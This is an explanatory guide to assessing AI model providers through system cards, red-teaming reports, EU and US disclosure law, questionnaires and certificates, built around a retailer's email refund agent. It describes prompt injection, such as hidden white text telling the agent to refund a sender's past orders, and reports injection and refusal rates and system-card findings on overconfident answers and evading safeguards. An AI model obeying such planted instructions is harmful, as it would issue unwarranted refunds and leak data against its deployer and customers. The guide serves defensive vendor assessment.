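# Assessing AI model providers from their system cards and red-teaming reports: what a deployer can verify

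## The documents, the buyers and the limits of access

A company that builds a product on a large language model usually rents access to the model, sending text over the internet to machines that another company runs and getting text back. The provider is the company that trained the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The deployer is the company that uses the model in its product and is responsible for what it does. Before signing a contract, and at intervals afterwards, a careful deployer carries out a vendor assessment, a structured check of the risks that come with a supplier. For an AI model, most of the evidence comes from the supplier, mainly in the system card, where the provider reports a new model's tests, known faults and safeguards.

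### From provider to deployer

Up to four companies can be involved in supplying and using a model. The provider trains the model. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, runs it on its own machines and sells access under its own contract. An application vendor builds the model into a product, such as a customer-service tool, and the deployer uses that product. One company often fills several of these roles. Google, for example, both trains and hosts models, and a deployer with its own developers needs no application vendor. Buyers can also get the same model through different sellers. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 on its own platform and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to its product page, *Claude Fable*.

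Each company can see quite different information. The provider holds the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds), the training data, the complete test records, and experimental versions that it does not sell. It knows much less about what any one customer has connected the model to. The cloud host can see which account calls which model, and how often. The terms of service determine whether its staff or the provider's may read the messages. The application vendor writes the instructions, picks the model and keeps the logs, and it can switch models without telling anyone unless its contract requires notice. The deployer knows how much damage a mistake would do and who would bear it, but if it bought a finished product, it may not even know which model the product uses.

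Application vendors and deployers normally have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the weights, the training data or the provider's internal records. For example, a deployer can send the same complaint a hundred times and count the polite replies, but it cannot examine the model to find out why a particular reply was rude.

### A retailer's email agent

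In this example, a retailer answers customer email with an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write. The agent reads 50,000 messages a month, looks up customer records and can issue refunds. The retailer is the deployer, and it accesses the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another.

The retailer steers the agent with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message. For example, the retailer might instruct the agent to refund only orders delivered in the past 30 days.

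Anyone with an email account can write to this agent, which exposes it to prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material the model reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an email in which hidden text tells it to send recent internal communications to an outsider. The retailer might receive a complaint about a late parcel with an extra line, in white type on a white background, telling the agent to refund the sender's last five orders. The attack succeeds if the model follows that line as though it came from the retailer. Anthropic considers these attacks especially dangerous where a model can both read private data and act on a user's behalf, as the retailer's email agent can.

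Safeguards are protections added around the model rather than trained into it. In many of its own products, Anthropic runs probes that check incoming material for possible planted instructions. In some, it also uses a classifier (a small program that sorts inputs into categories) to block dangerous actions before they happen. For the retailer, a filter that screens each email before the agent reads it would be a safeguard.

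Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. For example, an employee might send the agent two hundred invented complaints, rewording them until one produces an undeserved refund.

### Why an ordinary software assessment fits badly

A vendor assessment should settle whether to buy, on what terms, and what to watch afterwards. For ordinary software, the buyer typically asks about security practices, certificates, past incidents and where data is stored, then files the answers until the next review. This routine relies on the product continuing to behave much as it did when examined. Conventional online software changes too, but unlike a language model, it handles a task such as refunds with code that a developer can read and that normally treats identical orders identically.

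Its behaviour is also probabilistic. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and usually picks one by chance, so two identical emails can get different replies. Testers therefore repeat each test and report a rate. Anthropic gave Opus 5, working as a coding agent, 61 requests that violated its usage policy, ten times each, and the model refused in 89.00% of runs. The test excluded the extra safeguards that may be present in live use. Neither yes nor no would be a true answer here to a reasonable questionnaire item such as "Does the product refuse harmful requests?" Even a small failure rate matters at high volume. If the email agent goes wrong once in 10,000 messages, the retailer has about five cases a month.

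Test results can also depend on configuration. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in long conversations touching on suicide and self-harm, and measured the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. That share was 69% (± 9 points) through the API with no system prompt and 90% (± 9) on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which supplies its own system prompt. In child-safety conversations the shares were 86% and 99%. On election integrity the share was 91% with or without the system prompt. A retailer that calls the API does not get the claude.ai prompt, and Anthropic encourages developers in sensitive settings to add comparable protections themselves.

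A single setting can affect a model's resistance to attack as much as a page of instructions can. Anthropic had an automated attacker plant instructions in coding tasks. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8, the attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts when the model used extended thinking (working through a problem in text before it answers) and in 17.44% when it did not. A deployer that turned thinking off to save money would have more than doubled the attacker's success rate. On Opus 5, the rates were 0.56% with thinking and 0.41% without, both low and, if anything, in the opposite order. A buyer's findings about a setting on one model may therefore not hold for the next.

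Finally, the product can change while the contract stays the same. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with safeguards that hand some requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is called a fallback. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that these safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Two days later it changed one of these safeguards, which covers work on frontier language models, so that it too triggered a fallback. The changelog at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 records the revision. Few retailers will ever trigger that particular safeguard, and Anthropic deserves credit for logging the change publicly, but the model's behavior changed without a new contract or a new model name. Some buyers guard against change by specifying a snapshot,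 a fixed version of a model with a dated or numbered name. A snapshot fixes the model's weights, but the safeguards around them may still change.

### The kinds of document

A model card describes one trained model, including what it is for, how it performed and where people should not use it. A system card describes the model as the provider releases it, together with the safeguards, the conditions of access and the reasoning behind the release. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), written at the software company Red Hat, likens the model to an engine and the system to a car. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. A document about the weights alone would describe both equally well, so a buyer could not tell from it which safeguards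 and access conditions applied.

A provider's system card describes the provider's own system. A retailer that gives the same model a refund tool and access to a customer database has built a different system, which no provider has tested.

A red-teaming report describes who attacked the model, what access they had, how many attempts they made and how often they succeeded. Providers usually include theirs in the system card. Outside testers sometimes publish their own, as the security firm Gray Swan did for the attack competition used as the basis for one of the tests in the Opus 5 card.

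A company-wide risk report covers all of a provider's models. Anthropic issued the first under its current policy in February 2026, and limited it to a small number of catastrophic risks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August edition ran to 186 pages and that new ones appear every three to six months. Anthropic's system cards depend on these reports, because each card mainly explains how the new model changes the latest overall assessment. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change, in one sentence, to recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and referred readers to the August report for the discussion.

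A safety framework contains the rules a provider uses to decide what protections a model needs before release. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic (2026) described, when announcing version 3.0, as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. It changes often, and its web page lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. These frameworks cover risks such as biological weapons and large-scale hacking, so a model that stays below every threshold can still make ordinary errors, such as refunding the wrong customer.

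System cards grew out of the much shorter model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019. A model card was to be a record of one to two pages under nine headings, from intended use to caveats. Their two worked examples covered a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. They wanted results broken down by group, such as age or skin type, and their intended readers included organisations deciding whether to adopt a model. In 2022 Meta introduced system cards that explained whole products, with the ranking of Instagram's feed as an early example. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, attributes this step to the limits of describing one model at a time. OpenAI's GPT-4 card of 2023 applied the name to the most capable general-purpose models and reported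 adversarial testing by more than fifty experts. By 2026 cards had grown to book length, with more than 310 pages in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and roughly 190 and 210 in those for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

Providers do not yet use the same names for these documents. Google often publishes comparable safety material as a "model card", as Samadi observes, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect the lack of a common structure to confuse buyers comparing products. A buyer does better to judge a document by its contents than by its title.

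### Inside one system card

The table of contents of the Opus 5 system card, published on July 24, 2026, shows roughly what information a buyer gets.

| Chapter | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 10–11 | Training data, usage policy, which version the tests used |
| RSP evaluations | 12–34 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risk from misaligned behaviour |
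| Cyber | 35–50 | Ability to find and exploit software flaws; strength of the related safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 51–67 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias, elections |
| Agentic safety | 68–77 | Malicious use of agents; prompt injection |
| Alignment assessment | 78–118 | Misleading users, false or overconfident answers, ability to evade safeguards |
| Model welfare assessment | 119–147 | The model's apparent preferences and view of its circumstances |
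| Capabilities | 148–190 | Scores in coding, mathematics, search, office work, healthcare and languages |
| Appendix | from 191 | Technical notes on three of the capability tests |

About seven of these pages cover prompt injection, probably the retailer's most pressing concern. They have headings for external red teaming, coding, computer use and browser use, but none for customer email. The closest match is the external red-teaming test, in which attackers tried, among other things, to extract private data and cause unintended payments.

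Other relevant material is in places a retailer might not think to look. In the alignment chapter, for example, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. That matters to any company whose agent explains its returns policy to customers.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. Unless it notes otherwise, it tested the final model snapshot with safeguards in place. The exceptions include tests that matter to deployers of agents. Anthropic ran the external prompt-injection test without additional safeguards, and it ran a test of automated influence campaigns on a version of the model with reduced training against harmful behaviour. Deployers therefore need to check the test conditions for each table.

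OpenAI publishes a short overview of GPT-6 Astra that makes seven points and links to the full card. One point is that the model is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor, but the overview gives no number for this. Anthropic's cards have only an executive summary, but their chapter order is stable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November card, covers RSP evaluations, cyber, safeguards, agentic safety and alignment in the same order and under the same chapter numbers.

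## Collecting the documents a buyer can obtain

A buyer can download a provider's system card, usage policy and safety framework without speaking to anyone. In the European Union, a provider must also supply certain information to companies that build on its model. A provider will usually show some material, such as a detailed security audit, only to a customer that has signed a confidentiality agreement. The fullest test records go to regulators or never leave the company. A buyer should know which of these applies to a document before requesting it, because a request that cites a legal duty is harder to refuse than a general questionnaire, and a request for a regulator's file will usually fail.

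The retailer with the email agent can start with what is public. It should collect the system card for the exact model it plans to use, the usage policy (the provider's rules on permitted and forbidden uses), the safety framework, the developer documentation and the contract terms. It should save dated copies rather than links, because cards can change after publication, as the one for Fable 5 did, and with only a link it might later be unable to show which text it relied on. A retailer that buys a finished customer-service product has to start by asking the application vendor which model and version the product uses, and which host it runs through.

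### The European right to documentation

A buyer's most useful right comes from the EU's AI Act and covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, as large language models can. Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider of such a model must draw up information, keep it current and make it available to companies that intend to integrate the model into their own AI systems. Because the duty extends to companies that only intend to use the model, a buyer can ask for the information before signing a contract. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the information must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII. The provider may still protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

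Whether a retailer holds this right depends on the Act's definitions, which are narrower than everyday usage. Under the Act, a company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, and a company that uses a system is a deployer. The right belongs to the "downstream provider", which Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* defines as the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, whether its own or another company's. A retailer that writes its own email agent on top of an API probably qualifies. If the retailer buys a finished product instead, the vendor holds the right, and the retailer has to ask the vendor to pass the information on.

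The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum content. It includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system that can use it, the usage policy, the release date, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The retailer can use some of this, for instance to find out how long an email thread the model can take in at once. But the list does not include test results, red teaming or known faults.

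Article 53 sets no deadline for a reply, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts prepared this voluntary code, which providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. It does not list Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code's deadline does not bind a provider that has not signed, but that provider must still comply with Article 53 and use other adequate means to show the Commission that it does.

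The commitments appear in the Code's Transparency Chapter. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is an unofficial copy. Signatories commit to publishing contact details for downstream companies and giving those companies the latest documentation intended for them. If a company requests more information that it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own system, signatories must supply it within a reasonable time, and within 14 days of the request except in exceptional circumstances. They also commit to updating the documentation when the model changes and keeping old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

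Signatories can record all this in the European Commission's standard template, the *Model Documentation Form*. Tick boxes beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities or downstream companies. Providers should give downstream companies the information marked for them without waiting for a request, but the authorities have to ask for theirs.

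| Subject | Fields for downstream companies | Fields for authorities only |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name, public versions, release dates, any earlier model it derives from | Evidence of authenticity, such as a cryptographic fingerprint or the address of the service |
| Size and design | General architecture; a size range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters | More exact parameter count (AI Office only); key design specifications |
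| Use | Usage policy, intended or restricted uses, suitable kinds of system, means of integration | None |
| Training data | Types, broad sources, methods of cleaning and filtering | Volume, how the provider obtained and selected it, measures against unsuitable or biased material |
| Training process | None | Main steps, reasons for design choices, duration, computing power, energy |
| Safety test results | None | None in this form |

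The descriptive fields for downstream companies come to about 1,100 words at the form's recommended lengths, a small fraction of a 200-page system card. The form is most useful for facts that cards tend to leave out or scatter. It gives "customer support" as an example of an intended use, so the retailer can check whether the provider names or restricts that use. Only the authorities receive the authenticity field, which would have helped a buyer confirm which model it is being served.

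### The safety reports that go to the AI Office

The Act does require providers to record their test results, but in a separate file. For models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, the European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) calls for a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, of the red-teaming measures. Providers prepare this file for the AI Office and national authorities, which can request it. Downstream companies have no right to request it, although it contains the information a buyer would most like to have.

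The Code's Safety and Security Chapter follows the same division. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures ready for the AI Office and send it a Model Report on each model's systemic risks. They publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove material that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Signatories also report serious incidents to the authorities, but a retailer whose agent runs on the same model would not receive those reports. The reports are due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for serious harm to property.

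Buyers do not get the full file because a complete account of how testers got past a filter would help the next attacker, and because the AI Office can demand details that a competitor should not see. A buyer in Europe therefore relies on a regulator having read the file, without being told what the regulator concluded.

The best way around this is to ask a narrow question. Article 53 requires providers to give enough information for an understanding of the model's "limitations", and signatories have committed to supplying additional information necessary for that understanding. The retailer could ask how often instructions planted in emails led the model to make an unwanted payment, with the settings the retailer intends to use and without the provider's additional safeguards. This is easier to justify as necessary than a request for all red-teaming records. If the provider says the figure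 is confidential, the retailer can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement. If the provider says it never ran such a test, the retailer has to run its own.

### What European authorities can enforce now

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and demand corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

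If a provider ignores a buyer's request for documents, a fine is unlikely to follow quickly. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Companies that build on a model can, however, report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 to the Commission, as its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. The complainant must give its name, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the case. A retailer should therefore make its request in writing, cite Article 53(1)(b), and keep both the request and any reply. The Commission treats complaints confidentially, but a small customer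 that depends on one provider may still hesitate to file one.

The complaints channel covers only models that a provider has placed on the EU market. Article 53(2) exempts from the documentation duties any model released under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless it poses systemic risk. A retailer that downloads a small open model may therefore have no right to documents beyond what the developer chose to publish.

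### California, New York and federal purchasing

American law relies mainly on publication. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), the larger of these developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

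Developers must also publish transparency reports. Large developers' reports summarise the catastrophic risk assessments carried out under the framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists these items for New York's law and notes that California's reports are identical. The retailer should look for the reports both in the system card and on a separate page. A developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models, normally every three months.

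The statute also bars a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The rule gives a buyer some extra reason to believe a system card's claims about biological weapons or large-scale hacking. It adds little support for the claims that matter most to the retailer, because a provider that overstated how well its model follows a refund policy would probably not break it.

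The value of a duty to follow a framework depends on what the framework promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not only due to strict criteria. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

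Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, it is hard to show that it broke that promise. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may act better or worse than its score suggests. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have also changed since they were scored. The retailer's likely losses are ordinary, so a framework score is at most a minor factor in choosing between providers.

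Governor Hochul signed New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to California's law. They also gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Those rules could eventually require more than California does, but a buyer assessing a model in December 2026 cannot rely on them.

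The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, asks model vendors for cards and usage policies in its memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum gives private companies no rights, but a provider that sells to federal agencies should already have these documents ready, so a private buyer may as well ask for the same set.

### How much providers disclose in practice

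The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly project led from Stanford University. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company meets an indicator if it discloses a particular fact well enough, and the facts range from the sources of training data to the effects of the model after release. The mean score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

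The mean had been 58 in 2024, but the two years are not directly comparable. The team rewrote the indicators and required more useful detail for some of them. Fewer companies also agreed to submit a report on their own practices: 30% of those contacted, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. The team gathered the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher. But some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, was one of the three highest scorers in 2025, yet it stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used in training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

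Wan and colleagues found that companies test their main models extensively but often give too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may recall answers it could not have worked out, and its score will overstate how well it handles new material. A retailer comparing two models on a published customer-service test could not tell whether this had happened to either.

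Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero in the index for basic public information about the model, which includes its size and architecture. All four have signed the Code of Practice in full, so a company building on their models can use the European right to ask for a general description of the architecture and at least a size range. The retailer will learn little about refunds from these facts, but requesting them takes little effort, and the reply shows how the provider handles such requests.

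The index measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are. IBM's score of 95 therefore does not show that an IBM model would resist a planted instruction better than one from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Buyers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, depend even more on what the developer chooses to write. Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, as of January 11, 2026 (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). Of these, 99.6% had some kind of model card, 85.0% stated a licence, 75.2% had fields about safety, and only 21.2% referred to a usage policy.

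Chae and colleagues measured depth by counting words related to safety and governance, using a list based on US government guidance. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation between models, and the developer's identity was a better predictor. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a popular model is well documented. Counting words is a crude method, because a card can score by warning that the model "may generate harmful content" without reporting any tests. The researchers found many disclaimers of this kind, so the 75.2% figure probably overstates how many cards would help a buyer.

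Even a diligent buyer may have trouble finding the right passage, because section names vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for usage information. Over 90% of the cards covered architecture and performance measures, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

Mamirov and colleagues then built an automated scorer that searches the web for public documents about a model. Three language models vote on whether the documents cover each topic in detail, in passing or not at all. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The leading companies, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, and most others scored below 60%.

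This puts xAI near the top of one ranking, while it shares last place in the Stanford index. The difference is probably due largely to what each study counts. The automated scorer gives 45% of its marks to safety evaluation and critical risks, where a detailed card earns a lot. The Stanford index gives 34 of its 100 indicators to the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and others to the model's use and effects after release. The methods differ too. Wan and colleagues also used AI agents to look for documents, but people checked everything the agents found because the agents were not reliable enough to replace them. A buyer who is shown a transparency score in a sales presentation should ask for the list of questions behind it and look up the few that concern its own application. For example, red-teaming results are worth only one mark in a hundred in the automated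 scorer's scheme.

### What to request, and what to do after a refusal

The requests below suit a company like the retailer, which builds its own agent on a provider's API. A company that buys a finished product should send the same list to its application vendor.

| Document | Basis for asking | If the provider refuses or has none |
|---|---|---|
| System card or model card | Usually public; SB 53 requires transparency reports for frontier models | Treat missing tests as tests nobody ran; run them or choose another model |
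| Usage policy | Usually public; Annex XII in the EU | Do not build until the contract states which uses the provider allows |
| Safety framework | Public for large frontier developers under SB 53 | Record the gap; give it more weight if the application touches weapons, hacking or critical infrastructure |
| Summary of training content | Public under Article 53(1)(d) | Write to the provider, then use the Commission's complaints channel |
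| Annex XII information | Article 53(1)(b), for companies that integrate the model | Cite the article in writing; with a Code signatory, complain if 14 days pass without an answer |
| Further detail on capabilities and limitations | Article 53(1)(b) and the Code's Transparency Chapter | Narrow the question to the application and offer a confidentiality agreement before complaining |
| Full evaluation and red-teaming records | None for a buyer; the AI Office can request them | Ask for the one or two results closest to the application, under a confidentiality agreement |
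| Reports of serious incidents | None for a buyer; Code signatories send them to authorities | Negotiate a duty to notify customers in the contract |
| Security certificates and audit reports | Commercial practice, often under a confidentiality agreement | Ask for a summary or the auditor's letter; limit the data the agent can reach |
| Name and version of the model inside a finished product | The contract with the application vendor | Make disclosure, and notice of any change, a condition of purchase |

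## What questionnaires and certificates establish

Several of the organizations that issue the standard supplier questionnaires and security certificates have added AI to them since 2025, so a retailer assessing a model provider can start with forms its purchasing staff already know. Questionnaires and certificates give good evidence about how a provider runs its business, such as who can open customers' data, but very little about how its model handles a hostile email.

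### What the questionnaires ask

The Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire comes from Shared Assessments, a consortium that major banks and audit firms formed in 2005. According to Rescana, a company that assesses vendor risk, a supplier answers it once and reuses the answers with many buyers. The longest version has 1,936 questions and the shortest 128, according to stateofai.pages.dev, an unsigned site about AI purchasing. For the 2026 edition, Shared Assessments added references to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Reusing answers saves suppliers and buyers work, but answers written for every customer cannot cover one retailer's system prompt and settings.

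The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, covers AI in more detail in its AI Controls Matrix, which lists 247 control objectives in 18 subject areas. A control is a measure against a particular risk, such as closing an employee's account on the day they leave. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 13 controls in the Model Security area, which deals with threats such as prompt injection and unauthorised access to a model. According to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, the matrix also names an owner for each control, which can be the model provider, the customer or both. A retailer that writes its own agent will therefore have to answer some of the questions itself.

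A companion questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, turns the matrix into 320 questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CCM and CAIQ FAQ* (2023) explains that the older cloud services questionnaire, on which it is based, uses yes/no questions. The sample controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) include "Establish audit policies" and "Implement model integrity checks". A provider can support a "yes" on integrity checks with records showing that the weights on its servers match the file it approved. On prompt injection, a provider could truthfully answer "yes, we have controls" whether its model follows one planted instruction in five or one in five thousand.

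Some industries have their own forms. *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* (stateofai.pages.dev) reports that FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share security information, has published a three-tier vendor evaluation framework.

The questions below are examples the retailer might send, in the style of these forms.

| Question | What could back the answer | What the retailer learns |
|---|---|---|
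| Do you close leavers' accounts promptly? | An auditor's check of a sample of leavers | Whether the control worked for that sample |
| Do you have a procedure for data breaches? | The procedure, plus records of a drill or a real incident | Whether staff have used it |
| Do you check that the approved model is the one in service? | Release records and matching file fingerprints | Whether the provider checks, though not which model answered a given email |
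| Do you test for prompt injection? | The system card | That a test took place |
| How often does the model obey a planted instruction? | The system card, if it has a suitable test | A rate under the provider's settings |
| Does the model explain our returns policy correctly? | Nothing the provider has | Nothing until the retailer tests it |

RockCyber's *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026), a consultancy's guide for buyers, describes a familiar reply to such questions, consisting of a policy document, a model card and an assurance that the vendor takes safety seriously. The guide dismisses this as "a claim about a claim" and ranks model cards at the bottom of its scale of evidence because the vendor wrote them. That ranking is fair as a judgement of independence, but a detailed card at least gives a number for injection rates and the conditions of the test, which a "yes" on a questionnaire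 does not. If a provider answers by pointing to its card, the retailer should read the relevant test there and not count the questionnaire as separate evidence.

### What an auditor can see

Many of the emails that the retailer's agent reads contain names, addresses and details of complaints. Prompting the model will not reveal who at the provider can open those emails, or whether anyone would notice if an outsider copied them. An auditor can inspect the access lists, pick thirty former employees and check when each one's account was closed. Such checks are the best argument for certificates. They cover data handling, access and incident procedures, where a failure could hurt the retailer as badly as a successful prompt injection, and no chapter of the Opus 5 system card is devoted to these subjects.

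Five instruments come up most often.

| Instrument | Who examines | What they examine | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | An accountancy firm | Whether a company's controls worked in practice | A past period, often 6 to 12 months | Products outside the scope; how the model behaves |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | The system for managing information security | Three years, with yearly checks | Sites and services outside the certificate; how the model behaves |
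| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The system for managing AI | Three years, with yearly checks | Any measured result for a particular model |
| STAR for AI | Level 1: the company itself. Level 2: an outside auditor | Controls from the AI Controls Matrix | The date of the answers or of the audit | At Level 1, any independent check |
| AIUC-1 | An auditor, plus testers from the company that wrote the standard | A particular AI agent | A yearly audit, with tests each quarter | Other agents, and other configurations of the same one |

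SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The cheaper Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date, so a buyer should ask for Type II. A full Type II report lists each control, the auditor's test of it and any exceptions the auditor found. Buyers tend to skip two other passages. One names the suppliers, often cloud hosts, whose controls the auditor did not examine. The other lists the controls that customers must operate themselves, such as keeping their API keys out of public files.

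*AI Accuracy*, from the accounting firm Sensiba, describes SOC reports as focused on IT controls and not built to validate a model's accuracy. Sensiba sells a separate report for that purpose, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but the description fits the contents of a SOC 2 report.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on July 28, lists the company's certificates by product. The API platform, on which the retailer's own agent would run, is in scope for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701. OpenAI Presence, a managed service for customer-facing voice and chat agents, is in scope for only two of the three. A retailer that bought Presence to avoid writing its own agent would therefore be using a product with fewer certificates.

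The product list is a better document to save than the general descriptions, which are easier to misread. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes "our products" as certified without listing them in that sentence, and a customer asked on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Trust Portal compliance certifications*, whether every certificate applied to the API.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. Customers need an account on the portal to read it. OpenAI does not list the AICPA's fifth category, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes information completely and accurately. Its absence is a reason not to treat the report as evidence of correct answers, though even that category would not have produced an injection rate. The auditor's tests also cannot cover changes OpenAI made after June 30, 2026.

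OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists an ISO 42001 management system covering its consumer and business products and models. It also lists STAR Level 1, which means that OpenAI answered a questionnaire and filed its answers publicly. The page states that the Cloud Security Alliance's registry has "evaluated" the products, although the badge on the same page reads "Self-Assessment". The filing has some value because a false public answer is embarrassing, but nobody outside the company had to check the answers.

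Anthropic lists ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and SOC 2 Types I and II for its commercial products, including the API, and supplies copies on request through its portal. The two companies are therefore nearly equal on the main certificates, which give the retailer little basis for choosing between them. If the retailer uses Claude through Amazon or another cloud host, it also needs the host's certificates, because its customers' emails pass through the host's machines.

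### A valid certificate and an unknown injection rate

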